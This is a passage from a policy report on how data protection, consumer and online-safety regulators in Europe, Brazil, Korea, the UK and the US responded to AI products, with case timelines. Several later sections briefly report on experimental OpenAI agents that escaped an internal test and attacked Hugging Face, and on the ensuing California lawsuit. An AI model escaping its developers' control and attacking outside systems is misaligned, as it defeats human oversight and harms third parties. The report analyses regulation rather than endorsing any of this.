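In February 2025, OpenAI told the authority about ChatGPT Agent, which can compare flight prices or book a restaurant table for a user. Staff read the impact assessment and asked for a demonstration of the system's back end so they could see the guardrails themselves. OpenAI then rewrote the safety and privacy part of a help page, linked to it from the introductory screens and told users there to monitor the agent. The product launched in the EU in July.

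LinkedIn conceded more. In March 2025 it told the authority that it would start training its own models on European members' data in November. After the talks it reduced how much data it would use and the period the data would cover, added filters for sensitive material such as trade union content, and improved its measures to exclude under-18s' data. Unlike improvements to a help page, these changes affected what went into the model.

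The authority says it has not approved LinkedIn's training or found it compliant. That leaves room for a later complaint, but it also means that supervision produces no decision that anyone can challenge in court. Outsiders have no right to take part or to see what the authority recommended. Nearly everything the public knows about the results comes from the authority and the companies, and both have reason to present the talks as a success. In June 2024 Max Schrems, noyb's founder, accused the authority's new management of continuing to make illegal "deals" with American technology companies (noyb, 2024).

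### The promises about private messages

AI agents can now connect to a person's email and direct messages, and several large companies had planned to train their models on what the agents found there. After several weeks of talks, the companies promised not to, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (4 December 2026). This is the most recent result of supervision and may be the most substantial.

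The authority had told the companies that training on private communications "is not compliant with the GDPR". It is rarely this definite about AI training. It was concerned partly about the other people in the conversations, who probably don't know that their friend or colleague uses an agent and can hardly object. Several companies also promised not to train on especially sensitive data, such as health information, though talks about this are continuing.

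If the companies keep these promises, a large amount of private text will stay out of future models, though the agents can still read the messages. But the authority named no company and did not publish the commitments, so users can't tell whether their email provider made one. The authority mentioned no complaint in its statement and appears to have raised the issue itself.

### Meta's pause in Europe

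In March 2024 Meta told the Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it wanted to train its language model on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram, according to the commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI*. The DPC asked questions, and Meta postponed its plans. By late May the DPC seemed satisfied, saying that its enquiries "have been addressed" and that Meta had given users four weeks' notice, according to Euronews' *Meta faces complaints in 11 countries over data use for AI* (2024). Training was to begin on 26 June.

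noyb filed complaints in eleven countries on 6 June. It argued that Meta had no legitimate interest in using the posts, had described its purpose too vaguely and had discouraged people from objecting. It also warned that Meta couldn't take the data out again once training had begun. It asked the authorities to stop the processing under Article 58 and to start the GDPR's urgent procedure under Article 66, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Meta’s AI Arriving in Europe*.

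Eight days later, Meta paused. The Data Protection Commission attributed the decision to "intensive engagement" between itself and the company (*The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI*, 2024), while Fortune (2024) credited noyb.

Fortune's version leaves out the authority's request, without which Meta would probably have gone ahead. But the authority's version doesn't explain why it wanted a pause two weeks after describing its questions as settled. During those two weeks, ten other national authorities received complaints asking for emergency measures. Meta said at the time that the Irish request came on behalf of the European authorities, and Hamburg's commissioner publicly supported it. The complaints therefore probably contributed to the pause. Meta also faced pressure from the British regulator, although noyb filed none of its eleven complaints in the UK. The regulator asked Meta to pause,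 citing concerns from British users, according to the ICO's *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024).

Silicon Republic reported that Meta called the pause a "step backwards for European innovation" and said it could not launch its Meta AI assistant in Europe for now. But Meta launched a text-only version in March 2025, before it had trained on any of the disputed posts. The pause thus made releasing the assistant less attractive, but not impossible. In the UK, Meta announced after only three months that it was restarting its plans.

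During the pause the DPC asked for the opinion that became Opinion 28/2024, and Meta revised its plans. Training on European posts began on 27 May 2025, eleven months late. By then Meta had:

- sent users new notices and given them more time to react;
- made the objection form simpler and available inside its apps;
- added measures to remove identifying details from the training data and filter the model's answers.

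Under the new conditions, Meta still trained on adults' public posts by default, and people who didn't want this had to object. Complainants who wanted better safeguards got some of them, but Meta did not adopt the opt-in that others wanted. The Cross-Border Data Forum commentary overstates the change when it says that the conditions "bore little resemblance" to the original proposal.

The DPC also required Meta to report on the safeguards, with the report due in October 2025 according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta to report to DPC on AI-model training* (2025). As with LinkedIn, the DPC did not approve the training.

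#### The German court challenge

A consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia made a last attempt to stop Meta's AI training by seeking an injunction in the Higher Regional Court in Cologne. The court refused on 23 May 2025, four days before training was due to start.

The judges had time for only a preliminary assessment. They accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and could not achieve its purpose equally well by milder means. They also gave weight to Meta's safeguards, the fact that the posts were already public, and users' ability to object or make their posts private. The Irish authority's decision not to intervene also favored Meta.

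Hamburg's commissioner had begun his own urgent procedure, but he dropped it after the ruling. The improvements that regulators obtained during the pause had made Meta's training easier to defend, which is a drawback for a complainant who wants to stop a project altogether.

### Grok's training on X posts

Between 7 May and 1 August 2024, X used Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by its sister company xAI. Many users discovered only in late July that X had switched on a setting that allowed this. Ireland's data protection authority had been in talks with X for months. It told the High Court that X had refused to stop using the data or to postpone the next version of Grok.

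The authority applied to the court for an urgent suspension on 6 August. Two days later X agreed to suspend its use of the posts it had collected in those three months. It made the promise permanent on 4 September, and the authority ended the case.

noyb's complaints came too late to cause the suspension. It filed them on 12 August, four days after X had backed down. Fortune listed eight countries and reported that noyb was asking for a full investigation and for the urgent procedure. The complaints may have made it harder for X to settle for a temporary promise, but the authority had already asked the court for a permanent solution.

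X's undertaking covered only one batch of posts and didn't require it to withdraw a model. noyb pointed out that nobody knew what had happened to data already in the system. Grok-2 came out in mid-August, a week after the authority went to court. In April 2025 the authority opened an inquiry into whether X's use of public posts to train Grok was lawful, a question the court case had left open.

### Brazil's order against Meta

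Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, issued an order against the same Meta plans that European regulators handled without one. Meta's new privacy policy took effect in Brazil on 26 June 2024. On 2 July the ANPD suspended the parts that allowed AI training on personal data, and threatened a fine of 50,000 reais for each day Meta disobeyed. It doubted that Meta had a valid legal basis for the training. It also objected that people received too little information and found it hard to opt out, and that the training data might include pictures of their children.

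The agency said it had opened the case itself. Idec, a Brazilian consumer group, had raised the matter with the authorities a few days earlier, so a complaint may have added to the urgency.

In mid-July Meta switched off its generative AI features in Brazil while it negotiated. The ANPD lifted its suspension on 30 August, after Meta agreed to notify users by email and in its apps, simplify the objection form, open it to people without an account, and exclude data from under-18s for the time being. Brazilians thus got in about two months many of the improvements that took eleven months in Europe.

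Meta could have paid the fine of roughly 9,000 dollars a day indefinitely, so the fine can't explain why it complied. Openly breaching a regulator's order in one of its largest markets would have harmed the company much more.

### Replika and DeepSeek

Italy's Garante has gone furthest. It banned the AI companion Replika from using Italians' data on 2 February 2023, two months before it acted against ChatGPT. Press reports and tests had shown that the app gave children sexually inappropriate replies and did not check their age. The Garante also thought an app designed to influence people's moods could harm emotionally fragile users. Replika's developer, Luka, had no EU establishment, so the Garante could act alone.

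Italy's data protection authority suspended its ban on Luka's chatbot Replika in June 2023, on condition that Luka add age checks and improve its privacy notice. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million and found that the age checks still had serious gaps.

Within days of the ban, Luka stopped Replika from taking part in erotic role play, which distressed many paying users. Luka's chief executive said the Italian order had nothing to do with the change. The timing casts some doubt on this, but Luka made the change worldwide and partly reversed it for existing users in March, while the ban was still in force.

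In January 2025 Euroconsumers, a coalition of consumer groups, complained to Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, about the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. On 28 January the Garante asked DeepSeek what data it collected, how it used the data for training and whether it stored any in China. DeepSeek answered that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The Garante found this answer entirely unsatisfactory and imposed an immediate ban on 30 January. The app had disappeared from Italian app stores the day before, though people could still reach the website.

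The ban was the longest interruption in this group and was still in force in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. The company also changed the least in this case in response to the data protection authority.

DeepSeek did more to satisfy South Korea's privacy regulator, which sent it questions at the end of January 2025 and recommended that it suspend the app while it fixed the problems. DeepSeek appointed a local representative, admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law and stopped new downloads on 15 February, though existing users could keep using the app. The regulator found that DeepSeek had been sending users' prompts, without their consent, to a company affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's owner. DeepSeek stopped this, published a Korean privacy policy, let users keep their prompts out of training and added an age check. Downloads resumed on 28 April.

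A likely reason for the difference is that DeepSeek accepted Korean jurisdiction and the regulator made clear how it could return to the market. In Italy, the dispute remained about whether the law applied to DeepSeek at all.

None of this restricted the underlying model. DeepSeek had published the parameters of R1, the model behind its sudden popularity, so other companies could run it on their own computers and a data protection ban could not recall it. People in Italy could still use R1 through an American service on the day of the ban.

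### Orders that left the product running

Italy's consumer and competition authority also opened a case against DeepSeek in June 2025, under the rules on unfair commercial practices. It alleged that DeepSeek didn't warn users clearly enough that its answers could be false. The chat window had just a short general notice, in English, that the text was AI-generated and for reference only.

DeepSeek had told the Garante that European law didn't apply to it, but it negotiated with the consumer authority. The authority closed the case in January 2026 without finding a breach, after DeepSeek made binding commitments to put clearer warnings in Italian where users would see them. DeepSeek also said it would work on reducing false answers. The authority welcomed this but accepted that no developer can yet eliminate them. DeepSeek risks a fine of up to €10 million if it breaks the commitments. The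 case is a useful precedent for complaints about inaccurate chatbots, but it suggests that a consumer authority will settle for clearer warnings.

Belgium's order of November 2026 has the clearest link to a complaint. *L’APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD* reports that people complained to the Autorité de protection des données about an app for building personalised chatbots, arguing that the company had no legal basis for using conversations to train and run its bots. The authority did not name the app.

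The authority partly agreed. It accepted that the company could train on ordinary conversations, because users could reasonably expect it and the company had put safeguards in place. But people also tell chatbots about their health, sexuality or religion. The company needed explicit consent to train on that data and had not obtained it. The company had also told users too little.

The company received a reprimand and four months to comply, after which it owes €1,000 a day for each of the two breaches it hasn't fixed. The app stays available in the meantime, and the parties had thirty days to appeal. It is difficult to separate sensitive remarks from ordinary ones in millions of conversations, so the company may find it simpler to ask everyone for consent or to stop training on chats. The decision could therefore matter to larger developers that train on conversations, although it doesn't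 bind the authorities that supervise them.

### Launches that companies held back themselves

Regulators rarely issue formal orders, but companies also delay models on their own because of the law. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), a study from the research group Centre for the Governance of AI, examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to their US release, companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK. The study counted 68 such cases across the two markets and tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation, above all data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any.

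Meta withheld or delayed about 26% of its releases in the EU, the highest share of the four companies. Delays have become rarer, and no public releases were delayed in the first five months of 2026. The paper suggests that companies have become better at compliance and that regulators have clarified the rules.

The study didn't measure adoption, although Euronews (2026) reported that it showed data protection rules "stalling AI adoption". Delays can also be short. The longest wait for a model that was the best available at the time was 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and European developers could already use that model through its API.

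The reasons for the delays are also uncertain, because the study had to infer them from public sources, including company statements. Many European policymakers believe companies slow their launches to make a political point, according to CEPA, a think tank. The companies say they are being prudent. Meta's assistant fits both explanations, since Meta blamed the assistant's absence on the training pause but later launched it without the training.

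### Why the companies gave way

As with ChatGPT in Italy, timing mattered more than fines. Google and Meta had announced launch dates, and while talks continued, their rivals had European users and they didn't. A regulator can ask for more time with very little effort. The companies could also end the delay fairly easily, because regulators mostly wanted notices, forms and filters.

A credible threat of further action also helped. X refused the DPC's requests until the DPC applied to the court, then gave in within two days. Supervision probably works partly because companies remember such cases. But a company willing to lose a country's users has little reason to negotiate, as DeepSeek's refusal in Italy shows.

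Complaints played a smaller part. The Belgian order resulted from one, and Euroconsumers' complaint probably led to the Garante's questions to DeepSeek. noyb's complaints about Meta had the largest effect. Unlike most complainants, noyb filed before training began, once Meta had announced its plan, and it filed in many countries at once, so one reluctant authority couldn't just ignore the matter. noyb also filed complaints about X in many countries, but only after the data had gone into training.

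### Did any case concern dangerous capabilities?

Regulators that delayed or stopped AI products objected to how companies collected data, what they told users and how they treated children. None acted because a model was unusually capable. Replika came closest to a safety case, since Italy's Garante worried that the chatbot might harm vulnerable people, but the danger came from how its developer, Luka, had designed and marketed the app.

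ChatGPT Agent is the clearest example of the limits of the DPC's mandate. OpenAI launched the product in July 2025 and, as a precaution, treated it as its first with "high" capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI defines this as the ability to give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. The DPC had by then spent months reviewing the product and had seen a demonstration of its guardrails, but it had no mandate to ask whether the agent could help someone make a weapon. The changes it reported obtaining were to the help page and the introductory screens.

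In 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its widely available Fable model and the restricted Mythos, as *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* notes. The Commerce Department imposed the controls on national security grounds, using a power that consumer and data protection authorities don't have.

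## How fast do these processes move?

Regulators have often got an AI product changed within weeks, but they usually take years to reach a final decision. Three intervals therefore need to be measured separately: how long an authority takes to act publicly, how long the product takes to change, and how long the authority takes to reach a decision that survives any appeal.

### Grok's sexualised images

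*Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026) reports that X rolled out an image generator based on Grok in December 2025. Users could upload a photo of a real person and ask Grok to undress them. *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (California Attorney General, 2026) cites an analysis of 20,000 images that Grok produced between Christmas and New Year. More than half showed people in minimal clothing, and some of those people appeared to be children.

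In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Her source, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, estimated that number from a sample, so "at least" is too firm.

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to respond (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, said on 7 January that it had also contacted X and xAI. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Two days later, X announced that the Grok account could no longer edit images of real people in revealing clothing, and that X would block such requests in countries where the images are illegal. X also limited the account's image tools to paying subscribers (RPC, 2026, *Online safety regulators investigate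 X over Grok AI chatbot images*).

Counting from Christmas Day, the first change took 20 days. It is hard to tell which authority prompted it. California announced its investigation the same day as X's statement (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images*, 2026), and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok a few days earlier. Complaints seem to have mattered little, since Ofcom, the ICO and Ireland's Data Protection Commission all said they were responding to public reports.

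The change was also incomplete. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images on request, even when users said the people in them had not consented.

The table shows what became of the main cases. "Older" law means general consumer, privacy or data protection law, and "newer" means law written for online platforms.

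| Authority | Law | Formal step | Days after 25 December 2025 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Newer: Online Safety Act 2023 | Investigation, 12 January | 18 | Narrowed in October; no provisional findings announced |
| California attorney general | Mostly older: unfair competition and criminal law | Investigation, 14 January | 20 | No public result |
| European Commission | Newer: Digital Services Act 2022 | Investigation, 26 January | 32 | Undecided |
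| ICO | Older: UK data protection law | Investigations, 3 February | 40 | No decision announced |
| Ireland's Data Protection Commission | Older: GDPR | Inquiry, 16 February | 53 | No decision announced |
| Virginia and Oregon attorneys general | Older: consumer law | Lawsuits, 23 November | 333 | No ruling announced |

California moved quickly at first. On 16 January its attorney general told xAI to stop creating and distributing the images and gave it five days to explain how it would do so. The letter relied on the state's general unfair competition law and on a more specific statute about sexually explicit deepfakes. Barmann noted in late November that there had been no update since January.

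French prosecutors used criminal law instead. They searched X's Paris offices in early February and summoned Elon Musk for questioning (Chan, 2026, *Musk's Grok chatbot faces EU privacy investigation over sexualized deepfake images*).

### Was the newer law faster?

Regulators in the UK and the EU started earlier under the newer laws, but they have not yet reached a decision earlier. The UK's newer law, the Online Safety Act, also covers less than data protection law. Macfarlanes' *X marks the spot* explains that the Act does not apply to a chatbot that is neither a service for sharing content with other users nor a search service, and that cannot generate pornography. Ofcom therefore concluded on 3 February that it could investigate X, where the images spread, but not xAI, which had built Grok. The ICO opened investigations into both companies the same day, because data protection law covers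 developers as well as platforms.

Macfarlanes considers the ICO's route "arguably the more straightforward" one. British regulators launched their investigations within four weeks, as Macfarlanes emphasises, but ten months later neither regulator had announced a finding about the images.

The two EU investigations overlap because both authorities are asking whether X did enough checking before it released the Grok feature. The European Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Irish inquiry covers X's legal basis, its safeguards by design and its impact assessment, among other subjects (Data Protection Commission, 2026).

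Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X has published under the Digital Services Act (DSA) assessed Grok. She argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. If the Commission agrees, it can use those reports to prove the omission, but it would still have to show that X failed to reduce the risks.

National regulators can't speed this up, because once the Commission opens a DSA case, they lose the power to enforce the DSA against the same suspected breaches. Ireland's online safety regulator opened an investigation into X on 8 September, but it concerns age checks under a separate Irish code, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Investigation commenced into X under Online Safety Code* (2026).

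Earlier DSA cases suggest the wait could be long. The Commission opened its first case against X in December 2023 and two years later fined the company €120 million for transparency breaches. It accepted X's proposed fixes only in July 2026, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). A case against Meta that began in April 2024 has taken even longer. The Commission announced preliminary findings about scam advertisements on 3 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), and Meta can still respond before the Commission decides.

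The two state lawsuits came much later than the investigations, but the states want more than an explanation. Both are seeking damages and better safeguards, and Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, Barmann reported. Virginia alleges that X and xAI told consumers they were protected from abuse while marketing a "spicy mode" with weak safeguards. Both lawsuits make ordinary consumer protection claims, so the states didn't have to wait for a law about chatbots.

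### How long the other cases took

The table below counts days from a complaint or, where there was none, from the event that started the case. The starting points vary, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Case and starting point | First public step | First change for users | Decision or other outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy: bug, 20 March 2023 | 10 days | About 11 days (closed); 39 days (reopened with changes) | Fine after 593 days, annulled after 1,094 |
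| GPT-4 at the FTC: CAIDP's complaint, 30 March 2023 | 105 days, through a leak | None known | None after 1,346 days |
| ChatGPT in Canada: investigation announced, 4 April 2023 | Same day | Date not published | Non-binding findings after 1,128 days |
| Grok's training in the EU: X starts using posts, 7 May 2024 | 91 days | 93 days | Permanent promise after 120 days |
| Meta's training in the EU: noyb's complaints, 6 June 2024 | 8 days | 8 days (plan paused) | No ruling on its legality; training began after 355 days |
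| Meta's training in Brazil: new policy, 26 June 2024 | 6 days | About three weeks | Suspension lifted after 65 days |
| DeepSeek in Italy: release of R1, 20 January 2025 | 8 days | 9 days (app removed from stores) | Emergency ban after 10 days, still in force in March 2026 |
| ChatGPT's false murder story: noyb's complaint, 20 March 2025 | None | None known to result from the complaint | None after more than 600 days |
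| Grok's images: 25 December 2025 | 13 days or less | 20 days | None after 345 days |
| OpenAI's escaped agents in California: disclosure, 21 July 2026 | 70 days or less | None known to result from the case | Lawsuit after 118 days, no ruling |

In six of the ten cases, something changed for users within about three months. But none of the ten has yet produced a contested final decision that has been upheld in court. X's promise about training data came closest to a final result, but it was a settlement.

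The table also makes regulators look faster than they are, because cases in which nothing happened rarely attract attention. EPIC's 2024 complaint about OpenAI and at least one other have disappeared from public view. The 105 days in the GPT-4 row may not measure a response to CAIDP's complaint.

California moved relatively quickly in the case about escaped agents. It had already announced a formal investigation when it served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and it sued less than seven weeks later. The lawsuit only begins the slowest stage, but California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) describes a case about how OpenAI develops and tests models, so a court order could still affect future ones.

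### Models change faster than cases end

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. GPT-5.1 followed 97 days later, and GPT-5.2 came 29 days after that. OpenAI had released GPT-6 by September 2026 and GPT-6.2 by November. Some of these updates were small, but even GPT-5 and GPT-6 were only about thirteen months apart.

Canada's investigation took almost three times as long as that gap. noyb filed its complaint about the false murder story before GPT-5 came out, and the complaint was still pending after GPT-6.2 came out. An authority that wants to change a particular model therefore has to use interim measures or persuade the company early.

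A late decision can still matter if the company has kept the same practices, and companies replace models much more often than they overhaul how they collect data. For example, a ruling that OpenAI needs consent to train on certain data would affect its next model as much as the one in the complaint.

### Why decisions take so long

Investigators often begin with little more than screenshots and have to find out how the product works, what safeguards the company had, and who knew about the problem. Ofcom sent X formal demands for information. It also announced that researchers would test Grok in February and March using the regulator's own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, later told MPs, "Until we got into the investigation, we did not know" what Grok had done (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

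The company then has a right to defend itself. If Ofcom believes X broke the law, it must set out its provisional findings and evidence and let X answer before making a final decision. Rushing this step would give the company a good argument on appeal. Ofcom had not reached the provisional stage by 14 October, nine months after opening the case.

Ofcom has tried to save time by narrowing its investigation of X. Its investigators found that some accounts without age verification could see pornography on X, a problem not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed this immediately, and Ofcom stopped investigating whether X had broken its duties to protect children, without reaching a decision, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Users benefited quickly, but there is no ruling that would help in the next case.

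Data protection regulators make similar choices. The ICO announced in October that ten AI developers had changed their data practices (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). By then, it had not announced a decision in its formal case about Grok's images.

In the EU, passing a complaint between authorities may also take months. noyb's first complaint about OpenAI took nearly nine months to get from Vienna to a complaint-handling unit in Dublin. Consulting the other countries about the draft decision then takes more time.

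Appeals can take longer than the investigation. Ireland opened an inquiry into WhatsApp's privacy notices in December 2018 and fined the company €225 million in September 2021. WhatsApp challenged the EU board's part in that decision. In February 2026, more than seven years after the inquiry began, the Court of Justice ruled that the challenge was admissible and sent it back to a lower court to decide the merits.

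Authorities also have far fewer people than the companies they investigate. Ofcom has about 450 staff for online safety, but they cover everything from small pornography sites to Meta. Cheshire told MPs that Ofcom's head of legal and one other person were in court that week facing 50 lawyers from Meta, TikTok and X. He thought the regulator was about the right size but would need more resources, particularly to enforce a planned social media ban for children.

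Cheshire acknowledged that many people saw Ofcom as slow. He said this was partly because Ofcom had to spend a year and a half writing codes of practice before it could enforce them. That helps explain the quiet early period of the Online Safety Act, but it is less convincing for Grok, because X's duties on illegal content had already been in force for nine months when the images began to spread.

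### How often and how fast do EU authorities decide?

The typical GDPR complaint moves much faster than the cases about ChatGPT. In the European Commission's 2024 report on the regulation, the median time from receiving a complaint to closing it ranged from one to twelve months depending on the country, and was three months in Ireland.

These figures are a poor guide to how long a complaint about an AI model will take. A complaint counts as closed when the authority rejects it or the parties settle, and many complaints are simple, such as one about a shop that won't delete an old customer's address. The median also doesn't show how long the slowest cases take. The French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net complained about LinkedIn's targeted advertising in May 2018, within days of the GDPR taking effect. The Irish authority announced its decision, with a €310 million fine, in October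 2024.

noyb calculated from the authorities' statistics that only about 1.3% of their cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine, with rates of about 0.3% in Ireland and 0.1% in France. noyb regards this as evidence of weak enforcement, which is a reasonable reading for the largest companies. But the rate could also be low because most complaints are minor or mistaken, and an authority can change a company's behaviour without fining it. The rates are also hard to compare because countries count their cases differently.

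When someone complains about an AI model to get their own data corrected or deleted, the authority may arrange a settlement within months, although the Dutch complaint about ChatGPT took nineteen months to settle. A ruling on how the company trains its models will probably take years.

### The new EU deadlines

The EU's new procedural regulation will set deadlines for authorities handling cross-border GDPR cases. The lead authority will normally have fifteen months to circulate a draft decision, which it can extend by up to twelve months in complex cases. A simpler procedure for straightforward cases has a twelve-month limit. Authorities can also close a complaint early if the company has already fixed the problem and the complainant doesn't object.

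The regulation applies from 2 April 2027 and covers only complaints filed after it takes effect, so it won't help with noyb's complaints already pending in Dublin. If the rules had applied to the complaint about the murder story, counting from when Ireland took the lead in June 2025, the deadline would have been September 2026, or September 2027 with the full extension.

A difficult AI complaint filed on the first day could therefore wait until the middle of 2029 for a draft decision, even if the authority keeps to the timetable. The other authorities could then object, and the company could still go to court afterwards. The deadlines should help most with complaints that would otherwise go unhandled, but they are much too long for a complaint to stop a launch announced for the following month.

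They may also lead authorities to favour closing a complaint early, especially if the developer has already replaced the model. A complainant who wants a ruling should be ready to object.

### Export controls: a faster power

The US government can remove a model quickly when it doesn't have to go through an administrative complaint process. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They came back on 1 July, nineteen days later, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

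Export control law is designed to let the government act quickly. The government can restrict a technology for national security or foreign policy reasons without first proving that the company deceived or injured anyone. Congress also exempted most of these decisions from the usual rules on public consultation and the normal route to judicial review.

The same features make the power hard to check. A company has less chance to show that the government is wrong, and the public may never see the evidence. Lawfare's analysis treats the result as a licensing system in practice, although the executive order creating the government's voluntary testing framework disclaims any licensing requirement. Outsiders can send the Commerce Department information about a model, but they have no right to a decision. Export control law gives them no procedure like the one that lets GDPR complainants sue an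 authority that doesn't respond.

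## Can this route deal with the gravest risks, and can it be misused?

Complaints can address the gravest risks only where those risks involve a false claim, an injury to consumers or a misuse of personal data. In those cases, authorities can demand evidence that outsiders rarely see. But the laws are broad enough that an agency could use them for political ends, and the FTC's 2026 proposal on AI accuracy comes close to doing so. Laws written for frontier models suit safety complaints better, though California's does not appear to have led to a penalty as of early December 2026.

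### Risks that fall on everyone

Safety researchers most fear large cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape human control. Laws about customers and personal data are poorly suited to these harms, which could begin during testing and fall mostly on people who aren't customers.

However, developers make many public claims about safety, and a claim that misleads customers can be deceptive even if the danger it hides threatens everyone. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, three US digital rights groups that want to restrain the FTC, nonetheless write in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) that the agency has "ample authority" over AI companies' marketing and what they say about security.

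California's suit over OpenAI's escaped agents is the most direct attempt so far to use such claims in response to a loss of control. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI says it learned of the attack on Hugging Face only days later, when Hugging Face told it. A judge would have to examine how much control OpenAI had to decide whether its assurances of strict control were false.

But a company can avoid deception by being candid. If a developer announced that it tests dangerous models without safeguards and sometimes loses track of them, it would deceive nobody, but the tests would be no safer. If the court accepts California's nuisance claim, though, candour wouldn't defeat it.

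Investigations can also help by forcing companies to hand over internal documents, even if no case follows. The FTC may share what it obtains with other law enforcement agencies that agree to keep it confidential, so a consumer investigation could alert one with stronger powers. This works only if staff ask the right questions in time.

### For and against using existing powers

The law professor Woodrow Hartzog made an early case for relying on the FTC in *Unfair and Deceptive Robots* (2015). He argued that it should take the lead on consumer robots because it has broad powers, develops standards case by case, and is used to working with other regulators. He was concerned with products that spy on or manipulate their owners, so his argument also applies well to chatbots and AI companions.

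In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), Andrew Tutt proposed a new federal agency that could keep certain algorithms off the market until trials had shown that they were safe and effective, as the Food and Drug Administration does with medicines.

Tutt has the better argument for catastrophic risks, because an agency that works case by case learns from harm that has already happened, and some harms would be too large to learn from. But Congress has not created the agency he proposes, so for now campaigners who want a federal authority to act have to work with existing powers. Hartzog's argument is a good reason to expect some results from those powers.

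### Can these agencies judge a model's safety?

Consumer investigators often don't need machine learning expertise to bring a deception case. They compare what a company said with what it did, and a missing test is easy to understand. For example, the FTC didn't need machine learning experts to allege that DoNotPay had never compared its "robot lawyer" with a human lawyer.

An order to hold back a model is different, because somebody has to decide how dangerous the model is. Even developers struggle with this. OpenAI has said it has no definitive way to assess whether a model can work independently over long periods, and relies on substitute tests (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). An agency would have to judge the same tests with less experience of them.

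Enforcers' public statements can get important facts wrong. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office statement *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* attributes the Hugging Face attack to an experimental model that OpenAI had "released", although the agents had escaped from an internal test. A press office probably wrote that sentence, but under consumer law the difference between a released model and an internal one can decide a case.

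Agencies can get technical help. The FTC has had an Office of Technology since 2023, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests advanced models. Authorities can also hire outside evaluators, as any party to a lawsuit can hire expert witnesses. FTC privacy orders have long required companies to pay for independent assessments, and a similar order could cover safety tests. But an assessor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

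Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If authorities can obtain the results, they will have a better starting point than a company's own account.

### The FTC's proposed statement on accuracy

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. President Trump had ordered it the previous December as part of his campaign against state AI laws. The FTC's two commissioners both voted for it.

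The FTC argues that companies have spent years advertising their models as tools that give the best answer they can within technical limits, so users expect a model to aim for accuracy. It quotes the companies' marketing as evidence, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026). The FTC therefore says a company may be deceiving users if it secretly trains its model to pursue some other aim.

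Inside Privacy (2026) lists the FTC's examples: changing answers to advance an ideology, to satisfy political or public pressure, or to avoid liability under a state law. Ordinary hallucinations generally don't count, because the company didn't choose them. A company can protect itself by telling users about its aims, but not in the small print. Under the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), it must make clear that it is "prioritizing objectives different than those consumers requested or would otherwise expect".

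The main target among state laws is Colorado's AI Act, which can make developers liable when their customers' use of AI leads to discrimination. In its announcement, the FTC wrote that the law "appears to coerce companies" into changing their models' output. The FTC also argued that federal law overrides such a state law where the two conflict.

Part of this is sound. Suppose a company secretly instructed its chatbot to recommend products made by its investors. Users would have no way to notice, and many would choose differently if they knew. The think tank FDD argues more broadly in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that the integrity of AI's answers is a consumer protection issue because people now rely on it for financial, legal and medical guidance.

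### The objections

Most critics rely on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power over speech. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, accept that hidden advertising in a chatbot's answers may be deceptive. But they argue that the FTC can't enforce a general promise of objectivity without deciding for itself what is objective. Encyclopedias have promised accuracy and impartiality for a century, but the FTC has policed how publishers sold them, not whether the articles were balanced.

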